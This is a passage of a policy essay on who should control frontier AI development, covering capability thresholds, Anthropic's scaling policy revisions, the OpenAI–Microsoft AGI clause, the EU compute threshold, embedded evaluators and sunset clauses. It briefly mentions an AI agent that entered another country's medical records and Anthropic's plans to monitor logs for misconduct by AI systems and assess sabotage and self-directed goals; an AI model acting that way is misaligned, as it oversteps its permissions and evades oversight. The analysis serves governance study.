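Anthropic's position was quite modest for a holder of power. Amodei conceded that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. Both objections were also conditional. Congress could meet one condition by restricting the purchase of personal data, and engineers could meet the other by making the models more reliable. The refusal would be far more troubling if Anthropic were the only possible supplier, because its decisions about what to sell would then determine the country's defence policy.

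The dispute gives very little support, though, to the general case for developers keeping control. Even if the Pentagon is unfit to receive one power, Congress, a court or an international inspectorate may still be fit to receive another. And a company that judges the fitness of everyone who might replace it is in the same position as the king who decides when the small state is mature.

### The race case

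Kant gives the argument from competition some support. In the first appendix to *Perpetual Peace* (8:373), he says that nobody can expect a state to give up its constitution, even a despotic one, while other states might swallow it. He grants that despotism makes a state stronger against foreign enemies. Its ruler may therefore put off reform until a better time.

Kant's permission to delay reform protects a state from ceasing to exist, whereas a company that falls behind only loses customers and influence. If the company argues that its country would suffer if a foreign rival won, then the danger is to the country, and its government should surely decide what to do about it. Kant also lets a threatened ruler keep what he has, but not take more. A page later, he lists the excuses of unscrupulous politicians, including that we must conquer our neighbour because otherwise he will conquer us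 first. A developer that cites a rival as its reason for building the strongest system in the world and sharing control of it with nobody is closer to that excuse than to Kant's permission.

Competitive pressure is real, and even people who have left AI companies over safety say so. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writes that it pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. When OpenAI cancelled one of its models, some users promised to switch to Anthropic.

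Two invented companies, Alder and Birch, are equally advanced. Each can keep sole control of its releases or accept an outside board that can block them. The board's review takes time, so a company that accepts a board falls behind if the other doesn't. The table shows what each outcome is worth to Alder, in invented units. Birch's values are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Birch keeps sole control | Birch accepts a board |
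|---|---|---|
| Alder keeps sole control | 2 | 3 |
| Alder accepts a board | 0 | 4 |

Both companies do best if both accept a board. But as long as Birch keeps sole control, Alder gets 2 by doing the same and nothing by accepting, so it waits. Birch faces the same payoffs and waits too. Each can truthfully say that it would accept a board if the other did, and each refusal confirms the other company's fears. If Alder thinks that Birch will accept with probability *p*, accepting is worth 4*p* to Alder, and keeping control is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is 2 + *p*. Alder therefore accepts only if it believes *p* is greater than two-thirds, which becomes harder to believe with each year that Birch refuses.

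If Alder would gain 5 instead of 3 by keeping control after Birch had given it up, Alder would never voluntarily accept a board, however much it trusted Birch. Alder could keep making the same public statement, but the statement would now be false.

An outsider could test the statement by offering both companies an agreement, enforced by an inspector, that binds neither until both have signed, so that Alder can sign without being exposed. The agreement is worth 4 to Alder and the present situation only 2, whether the tempting outcome is worth 3 or 5. If Alder still refuses, it may distrust the inspector or fear a third company that hasn't signed, and negotiators can work on both problems. If neither explains the refusal, Alder prefers sole control even when nobody could overtake it, so competition was not its reason for keeping control.

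States have failed before to end a race for a dangerous technology. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put the atomic bomb under international control. Bengio (2026), in an open letter to AI researchers, recalls that the plan collapsed within a year because neither side would leave the race first.

### What company leaders have said

The companies' leaders rarely claim a right to decide alone. In November 2025 Amodei told the American television programme *60 Minutes* that nobody had elected him or Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and that so few people making such decisions made him uncomfortable. In February 2026 Anthropic loosened a pledge to pause development, and an executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". According to the news site Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently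 suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

By September both Amodei and Altman were calling for slower development. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that they asked the UN Security Council to set safeguards and to keep the power of AI from concentrating in one company or country. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed that the companies could not be left to prevent disaster by themselves. But the US government, which has the most authority over both companies, rejected part of what Amodei and Altman proposed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to constrain it with new global institutions.

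A company risks little by asking for regulation if the people who could grant it are likely to refuse. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) cites experts who thought the two companies were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. That judgment may be unfair to people at the companies who sound quite frightened. But a company that wants outside control can accept some without waiting for a treaty.

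Bengio rejected the claim that the companies were trapped. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he told the Council, adding that the world shouldn't count on them to do so. In the letter two weeks later, he rejected the argument that America must reach self-improving AI before China does, along with each American company's belief that only it would use such AI morally. He also admitted that he had played down the dangers for years so he could keep doing work he loved. His claim that companies can slow down looks right at least for short periods, because OpenAI cancelled a major release five days after he spoke. A company that can drop a model can probably also wait for an outside inspection. It may not be able to bear a permanent handicap that its rivals escape, which is why Bengio wants licences that bind them all.

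In November 2026 the leaders argued in public about a different kind of handover, from people to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent systems, and recalled remarks by Amodei about turning over safety-critical decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering free will. He wrote that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes", though he supported letting it do particular tasks, such as driving a car, from start to finish. Castro reports that he accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing what they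 built.

Everyone in this exchange defended human control, but a model that obeys only Altman or only Amodei is also under human control, and the public has no say in it. Amodei's reply goes furthest towards addressing this, perhaps further than he intended. Writing about government by AI, he said that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". If that principle is sound, it also counts against a company that excludes the public from its decisions because it can make them more safely or quickly alone.

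### Telling a reason from a pretext

Outsiders can examine the reasons a company gives for delay, even though they can't see its motives. They need to test whether those reasons support the delay, because a reason can be good or bad whether or not the company is sincere.

A first test of a developer's reason for keeping control is whether anyone else could measure the danger. The danger behind Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons is measurable, because engineers can test how often a model picks the wrong target and agree in advance on an acceptable rate. A lead over a competitor can also be measured, at least roughly, in months. Whether society is ready for shared control is as hard to measure as whether the small state is "mature" enough for the king to leave as he promised.

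A danger justifies delay only if it will also shrink while the company waits, or if waiting will at least bring useful information, as the model of the king's delay showed. The danger from unreliable weapons software will probably shrink as the software improves. But AI models that know more about biology will not become safer to copy, so the risk of leaks is a reason to guard the model file permanently, whoever is in charge, not to postpone sharing decision-making. Competition is also no reason to postpone it if there will always be a rival a few months behind.

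A company's actions while it keeps control are often more revealing than its stated reasons for keeping it. Anthropic, for example, offered to work with the Pentagon on making autonomous weapons more reliable, though the Pentagon didn't accept. A company that worries about regulators' lack of expertise could train their staff and give them early access to its models. If it hires away their best people instead, it adds to the problem it cites as a reason to keep control. A company that cites pressure from rivals can publish the terms on which it would accept an oversight board alongside them.

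Even a good reason may not justify all the control that a company keeps. The risk of leaks justifies locking up the model file, and competition may justify refusing a slow approval process that rivals escape. Neither justifies weeks of silence after an AI agent has entered another country's medical records. Telling the Australian government promptly would have taken OpenAI very little time and given no one a dangerous model. Oversight of this kind also has to come early because, unless outsiders can see the test results, the incidents and the state of the race, only the company can judge whether its reasons for keeping the rest of its control are good.

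## Capability thresholds

The king could have limited his own discretion by promising to leave once the small state had thirty trained judges. AI companies do something similar when they set a capability threshold, a stated level of AI ability that requires a stated action once a model reaches it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research group GovAI, reports that Anthropic published the first set in 2023 and that eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies.

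For a threshold to work, someone has to define the level, test models against it, declare that a model has reached it, and then act. The level might be the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological weapon. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's own experts assess the models and draft a report. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They also propose changes to the definitions, and the board approves these after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to protect its public mission. The board and the trust have to approve a risk report only when the case for going ahead rests largely on the dangers that rivals' models pose anyway.

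A capability threshold has one advantage over the king's condition of thirty judges, which he could keep from being met by closing the law school. A company can't keep its models below a threshold without giving up what it is trying to build. To avoid the consequences of crossing it, the company has to misjudge the tests, keep quiet about the result or change the rule.

### Safeguards and transfers

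Nearly all existing thresholds trigger safeguards. A company that crosses one has to guard its model files better, block dangerous requests or publish an account of the risks, but it keeps all the decision-making power it had before. Anthropic's most serious threshold concerns AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. If the company reaches it, it plans to log all its critical development work, search the logs for misconduct by staff or AI systems, carry out ambitious security research and test its models' behaviour. It must also obtain an outside review if it has removed important information from the public version of its risk report. The reviewer may criticise the company's decision but can't change it.

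A rule for transferring control at a capability threshold would have to specify which decision is transferred, such as a veto over releases, and which person or institution receives it. The recipient would need staff and legal powers by the time the threshold was reached, or it would take over unprepared, as the Congo's government did when Belgium left. One solution is to set two thresholds. At the lower one, the company would start giving the recipient access and training its inspectors, and at the higher one, it would hand over the decision. (Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds with lighter requirements, though it is discussing safeguards.) The rule would also have to specify whether the company can ever take the decision back, and prevent it from changing the threshold on its own as its models get close.

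The bigger difficulty is that a company has a reason not to declare a threshold reached if it would then lose control. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic found a similar problem with thresholds for safeguards. It argued that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare higher thresholds reached, because doing so could lead to very costly measures or a pause. A threshold for transferring control would strengthen that incentive, so someone outside the company would have to run the tests and announce the result.

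### The promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, grouped safeguards into "AI Safety Levels". Under it, Anthropic would pause development and release if a model was about to reach the next level of ability before the matching safeguards were ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

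The promise had an exception from the start. Williams and Freund cite a passage that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. The second version, of October 2024, made the exception much broader by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if any rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

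Other changes before 2026 gave the company more leeway. In October 2024 it replaced tests specified in advance with a general duty to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold, and it extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six. It also turned a threshold for AI that can copy itself and operate independently into a "checkpoint", which prompted more testing instead of stricter safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated its third level of safeguards, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that level had to stop.

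Anthropic gave reasons for all of these changes, and some were good. Fixed tests go out of date quickly, and the three-month cycle had forced staff to rush. The company also admitted to small breaches, such as finishing one round of tests three days late, which it would probably not have disclosed if it were trying to deceive people. But most of the changes replaced something an outsider could check with something that required Anthropic's judgement.

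### The version that dropped it

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, which meant being able to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. In the same notice, Anthropic (2026) conceded that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make a full case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own.

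Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed AI R&D-4 and kept only a higher threshold for AI research. It also dropped the commitment to pause. (Anthropic had already promised to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its strongest models whether or not they crossed AI R&D-4, so it did not simply escape the work.)

Anthropic (2026) explained in its post on the new version that the thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models exist by the time such studies finish. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments to act, but the US government had moved towards promoting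 AI instead. A single company probably could not provide some of the later safeguards, including protection against the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND had called "currently not possible". The last reason was competition, since a company that paused alone could lose its influence to less careful rivals.

The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The strictest measures are now recommendations, and the company says it cannot commit to following them alone.

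Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to defend it. Anthropic could have kept the promise, paused and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have given it an incentive to argue that its models added little to the danger even when they added a lot. Or it could have admitted that it was unlikely to pause and offered something else. They think the last option was best, particularly because Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards and began to publish risk reports every three to six months that also cover some unreleased models.

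They also take the charge of a broken promise seriously. Many people had understood the commitment as binding, and Anthropic had not corrected them. A pause would have shown governments that the company believed its own warnings, whereas a report that admits a high risk and then defends going ahead is much easier to ignore. The charge seems fair, though limited. A reader in 2024 could have found the exception in a footnote, but Anthropic advertised the promise much more prominently. If the problem was ambiguous thresholds, the company could have kept the promise and asked somebody outside to resolve doubtful cases.

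Whatever one thinks of the company's honesty, the change reversed the burden of proof. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and had to point to careless rivals to justify lowering them. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and adopts the stricter ones only in special circumstances. It is much as if a king who had to show every year why he couldn't leave yet were now allowed to stay until somebody proved that he could.

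Two promises to delay remain. The first applies if Anthropic has built, or will soon build, a model that crosses its threshold for AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon. It will then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Under the second, if every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay as needed to match them. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which Anthropic says is likely enough to prepare for and in which it would lose the most by pausing.

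### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. The April 2026 revision let the trust request outside reviews, and the May revision changed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The changes to the threshold for AI research matter more here. Since April, that threshold is met only if AI progress runs at double its earlier pace and AI doing the research is part of the reason. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, a ninefold gain in all. The pace has doubled if one year brings the gain of two normal years, which is 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

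In July Anthropic added that the threshold is not met if AI only makes up for a slowdown. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its earlier pace without AI, and AI doubles it, back to where it was. AI is then responsible for half of all progress, but the threshold is not met because the overall pace hasn't risen. Anthropic explained that it wants to detect AI improving itself at an accelerating rate. That is a sensible aim, but this was the third wording in five months, and the company was changing it while its own figures approached the threshold.

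The August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes a line from the private report that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that they had not. Anthropic had defined the threshold three times, and people with the same confidential data still could not agree about it.

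METR published this on 5 November. The next day Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the private material, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic declared in a filing to the American securities regulator that the threshold had been met. It based the declaration on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner points out that some of Anthropic's forecasts are not public, so readers can't assess the basis of the declaration.

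In the company's favour, it declared early. Evidence of acceleration comes from models that already exist, so a company that waits for proof will act late. The declaration also counts against the cynical prediction that a company will always judge its models to be just below the threshold. But it came after Anthropic had greatly reduced the consequences of crossing the threshold, which fits the company's own theory that heavy consequences discourage honest declarations.

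Three weeks later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company's plan for the threshold doesn't call for such a pause, but Anthropic had noted in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, the chief executive, wants a slower pace but still rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable. Because Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause, the pause in releases is voluntary, and the company can end it when it chooses.

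In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicts that companies will find a way round a threshold if a model crosses it harmlessly, and will treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it is technically below the line. If he is right, the thresholds describe fairly well what the companies worry about, but the companies' own judgement determines what they do.

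### The OpenAI and Microsoft clause

OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on a threshold that did transfer rights, though only between the two companies. Microsoft invested in OpenAI from 2019 and received a licence to its technology. The licence excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built AGI.

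Like the king, the board was therefore a judge in its own case, but it was tempted to act too early rather than too late, because declaring AGI would free OpenAI from its largest investor. Its definition of AGI was hardly easier to apply than "mature" would be for the small state. In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had also agreed on a financial test, which defined AGI as a system able to generate about $100 billion in profit. Accountants can check a profit, but a fairly ordinary system might meet this test, and it could exclude a very dangerous system that earned nothing.

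In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. They also reduced the consequences of a declaration. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products would run until 2032 and include models built after AGI. Verification would still end Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, and it could end Microsoft's access to confidential research methods early. The panel was an improvement, because neither company could decide alone that AGI had arrived. But the panel could act only after OpenAI had made a declaration, and the companies didn't explain in their announcement who would choose its members.

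OpenAI never gave the panel anything to verify. In April 2026 the companies amended their agreement again, so that OpenAI's payments run until 2030, subject to a cap, whatever its technology can do by then. Microsoft keeps a licence until 2032, though no longer an exclusive one. Both companies had good lawyers and billions of dollars at stake, and they chose dates over a capability threshold. They had other commercial reasons to renegotiate, but their choice is good evidence that such a threshold is hard to apply even when both sides have strong reasons to make it precise.

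### The EU's number

The European Union's AI Act (2024) relies on arithmetic instead. It imposes extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and it presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer can estimate the total before training starts. Training takes about six operations for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) and each token, or fragment of a word, in the training data:

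operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁵, operations, which is above the 10²⁵ threshold. Training the same model on 8 trillion tokens takes about 0.96 × 10²⁵ operations, just below it.

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel. Since August 2026 it has been able to order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. That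 power comes closer to an outside veto than anything in Anthropic's policy, though it doesn't give the public a say in how a company runs its laboratory.

The threshold is easy to apply because it measures training computation, but that is only a rough guide to danger. Developers get more capability from the same amount of computation each year, so a model just under the threshold today may be more capable than one that was well over it in 2024. A model can also perform better by using more computation when it answers a question, which the threshold doesn't count. Legislators knew the threshold would become outdated and let the Commission change it.

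| Threshold | Who wrote it | Who measures | Who declares it met | What follows | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's threshold for AI research | Anthropic | Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Safeguards and reports | Anthropic's board |
| OpenAI and Microsoft, before October 2025 | Both companies | OpenAI | OpenAI's board | Microsoft has no licence to AGI | Both companies together |
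| OpenAI and Microsoft, October 2025 to April 2026 | Both companies | OpenAI, then an expert panel | OpenAI, once the panel agrees | Microsoft loses its revenue share | Both companies together |
| EU training threshold | EU legislators | The developer | The law presumes it, and the Commission can decide otherwise | Legal duties on safety | The Commission |

Anthropic's design removes the least discretion, because a company that dislikes what a threshold would require can reinterpret its evidence or amend the definition. Its changelog at least makes the amendments public. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft restrained it more, since neither company could change the clause without the other's agreement. But the contract didn't protect outsiders, because the two companies could drop the clause when it suited them both. The EU's rule leaves a developer almost no choice over whether it has crossed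 the threshold, except in how it counts compute. A public body that doesn't profit from the models decides on exceptions and on the number itself.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders can reduce a company's discretion over how it measures capabilities by observing the process. In September 2026 Amodei promised to give evaluators lasting access like that of employees, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. The following month six people from METR started work at Anthropic's offices. They have company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

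According to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, METR may publish its conclusions without a veto, but Anthropic can require it to remove certain sensitive information. METR may then disclose that it has removed something and whether its findings depended on it. Under earlier, worse terms, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have blocked their review altogether, though it removed nothing.

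The evaluators saw far more for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still freely state its main conclusions about risk. AP (2026) could report that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, but readers couldn't check much of the evidence and had to trust METR. Deeper access will probably keep leading to more redaction, because evaluators will see more secrets that they can't publish.

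OpenAI signed agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Each investigates an agreed subject and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but thinks the terms fall short of Altman's promise in September to match Anthropic's access. An assessor restricted to agreed subjects can miss a problem that an employee would hear about in casual conversation.

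None of these evaluators can stop a release or declare a threshold met. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, too many friends at the companies, and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies.

Gyges is right about authority but underrates publicity. METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic more than once. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the February 2026 report, found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. Five days before Anthropic declared its threshold for AI research met, METR had said that an earlier crossing was plausible. METR may have influenced that decision, although Anthropic had already warned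 investors on 2 November that it might meet the threshold imminently. The comparison with banks fails instead because a bank's supervisors work for a regulator that can punish the bank, while METR can only publish what Anthropic allows and hope that somebody acts.

American legislators may create the missing regulator. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the White House has told leading developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, and three bills now in Congress would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The strictest on this point, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. If it passed, once a company built such a model, the company would no longer decide whether to release it. It could still dispute the test results, but it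 could not settle the dispute by changing its own policy.

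## Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a power on a set day unless someone renews it. Unlike a capability threshold, which somebody has to declare a model has crossed, the date takes effect without a declaration. Suppose the king may govern the small state for five years, after which his authority lapses unless its assembly votes to extend it. Without the clause, he could keep the territory by doing nothing, and anyone who wanted him out would have to organise against him. With it, he has to win the vote to stay. Unlike the independence dates that the UN set for Libya and Somaliland, this date can move, so he can still stay if he has a good reason and convinces people who would rather he left.

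In the earlier model of waiting, a king who gained a little from ruling never gave up power, though an impartial judge would have reformed in year 2. If an assembly of his subjects voted every year on whether to extend his authority, it would agree twice and then refuse, matching the judge's answer. But a king who restarted the waiting period every year would still win every vote, so the sunset clause should also require him to publish last year's forecast next to this year's estimate.

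The length of the term matters too. An assembly that votes every month will soon stop paying attention, and one that votes every thirty years hardly limits the king. What happens after his authority lapses probably matters more. If his judges leave and nobody replaces them, the assembly will extend his authority however badly he governs, because it can't do without courts. It has a real choice only if its own courts are ready to take over, or if he has to leave in stages.

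### Who renews the power

An expiry date does little to limit a power if the holder can renew it. Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. For more than forty-five years, presidents have renewed the emergency over Iran that Jimmy Carter declared in November 1979. When the *Yale Law Journal* published *Manufactured Emergencies* (2020), the country had been under at least one state of emergency for four decades.

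Israel gives the decision to its parliament, with much the same result. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman notes in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) that an Israeli emergency can last no more than a year, but that a simple majority can renew it indefinitely, and that the country has been under one since its creation. A government in a parliamentary system normally controls a simple majority, so in effect it is still renewing its own power.

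### Two American surveillance laws

The US Congress is more independent of the president, and its surveillance laws provide the fullest record of what sunset clauses do. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act less than two months after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and set sixteen of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, the first full renewal made fourteen of them permanent in March 2006. The House had approved this by 251 to 174, and the Senate then approved it by 89 to 10.

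Congress kept an expiry date on the other two powers, and on a third that it had added in 2004. It extended all three several times with little change, most recently for four years in May 2011, by 72 votes to 23 in the Senate and 250 to 153 in the House. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was using its power to demand business records, one of the three, to collect the phone records of most Americans. Many legislators had not known about this when they voted to renew the power. The three powers expired in June 2015, and a day later Congress restored them without the bulk collection, by 338 to 88 in the House and 67 to 32 in the Senate. They lapsed again in March 2020. Each chamber passed a renewal that spring, but President Trump threatened a veto, the House dropped the bill, and the powers stayed lapsed.

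The other law is section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. It let intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each target. The agencies also pick up Americans' messages this way, and the FBI can search them without a warrant. The table leaves out two short extensions before 2024 and one in April 2026.

| Vote | House | Senate | Result |
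|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 293–129 | 69–28 | Enacted until the end of 2012 |
| 2012 | 301–118 | 73–23 | Renewed for five years |
| 2018 | 256–164 | 65–34 | Renewed for almost six years |
| April 2024 | 273–147 | 60–34 | Renewed for two years |
| 29 April 2026 | 235–191 | No vote | Three-year renewal failed |
| 30 April 2026 | 261–111 | Voice vote | Extended to 12 June |
| 11 June 2026 | 198–218 | No vote | Short extension failed |

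In 2024, a House amendment to the renewal that would have required a warrant for searches of Americans' messages failed on a 212 to 212 tie. The same dispute blocked every long renewal in 2026. House Republicans who wanted more privacy defeated a five-year plan in April, and Congress extended the law by ten days, as Nextgov's *Senate passes 10-day FISA extension after House revolt sinks long-term deal* (2026) reports. The House then passed a three-year version, but The Washington Times (2026) reports that the Senate declined to take it up. The law lost most of its remaining Democratic support because Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist with a background in mortgages, as acting director of national intelligence. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and a defender of the programme, called the prospect of Pulte searching Americans' data "a machine gun in the hand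 of a 5-year-old", according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026).

Section 702 expired for the first time on 12 June, but collection under it continued because a special court had approved another year of it in March, and the law lets existing orders run until they expire. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for tighter limits, puts the actual end of collection at March 2027. After that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the agencies will generally need an individual court order for each target, with evidence that the target works for a foreign power. Letting the government keep spying on foreigners under this stricter rule is a sensible fallback, and it probably made it easier for legislators to vote no.

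### Routine renewal

Critics of sunset clauses say that legislatures renew almost everything, so the clause only makes a permanent power look temporary. The surveillance record partly supports them. Section 702 survived three expiry dates in sixteen years, and most of the PATRIOT Act's temporary provisions are now permanent.

There is little systematic evidence on how often temporary laws lapse. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, complained that there was little empirical work on such laws. In the late 1970s, many American states made state agencies subject to expiry. In the best-known count, the campaign group Common Cause found in 1982 that the states had reviewed nearly 1,500 agencies and abolished about one in five. However, closing a minor licensing board is much easier than taking a power away from an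 intelligence service.

The share of laws that lapse is also a poor measure of what the clause achieves, because a holder may give something up to avoid a lapse. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, describes state sunset reviews as a bargaining tool that makes a legislature's threat to close an agency credible. Congress used this kind of bargaining to end the bulk collection of phone records. A similar threat may have changed the FBI's behaviour. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a report by the community news site anoni.net, cites the bureau's own figures, which show that its searches of Americans' data under section 702 fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. Congress wrote the FBI's internal approval rules into law in 2024, but most of the fall came too early for that law to be the main cause.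 The bureau may have cut its searches to improve its record before the vote, or in response to criticism that would have come anyway.

A less obvious drawback of sunset clauses is that they help new powers pass. *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation*, a study of the Israeli parliament, found that government bills with a sunset clause passed significantly more often than government bills in general, though they may have differed in other ways too. It also found that the government used temporary laws to overcome objections and avoid scrutiny. A legislator who would never grant a power permanently may grant it for three years, and after three years an agency has staff and habits that depend on it. A sunset clause is therefore much safer when it limits a power that somebody already holds, like the king's, than when it is used to win support for a new one.

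### Larger majorities each time

Ackerman proposes to make each renewal harder than the one before. He draws partly on the Roman Republic, which appointed about ninety dictators in three hundred years. Each could serve for at most six months, without renewal, and none overstayed. The consul who appointed a dictator could not choose himself. Ackerman doubts that a modern state could replace its leaders in the middle of a crisis, so he would leave them in office and restrict the emergency instead.

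Under his plan the executive can act alone for a week, or two weeks if the legislature isn't sitting. A simple majority can then continue the emergency for two or three months. The next two months need 60% of the votes, the two after that need 70%, and every later extension needs 80%. After about seven months, just over a fifth of legislators can end the emergency. The government has to keep persuading its opponents, who have the least reason to trust it, and everyone knows from the start that extensions will get harder to win.

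Section 702 was never an emergency measure in Ackerman's sense, but its renewal votes show how much difference the rule could make. Under the rule, the 2012 renewal would have needed only a majority. The 2018 renewal would have needed 60%, and it got 61% of the votes cast in the House and 66% in the Senate. The 2024 renewal would have needed 70%, but it got 65% in the House and 64% in the Senate, so the law would have lapsed without more votes. Its supporters would probably have won those votes by adding a warrant requirement, which half the House already wanted.

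HuffPost published a version of the plan in which Congress would pass the escalator as an ordinary statute, which a majority that couldn't reach 70% could repeal. South Africa put a milder rule in its 1996 constitution. Under section 37, a state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for no more than three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority of the members, and every later one needs 60%. The Assembly must hold a public debate before each extension, and the courts may decide whether the emergency is valid. Because the threshold never rises above 60%, a party with that share of the members can keep extending an emergency indefinitely.

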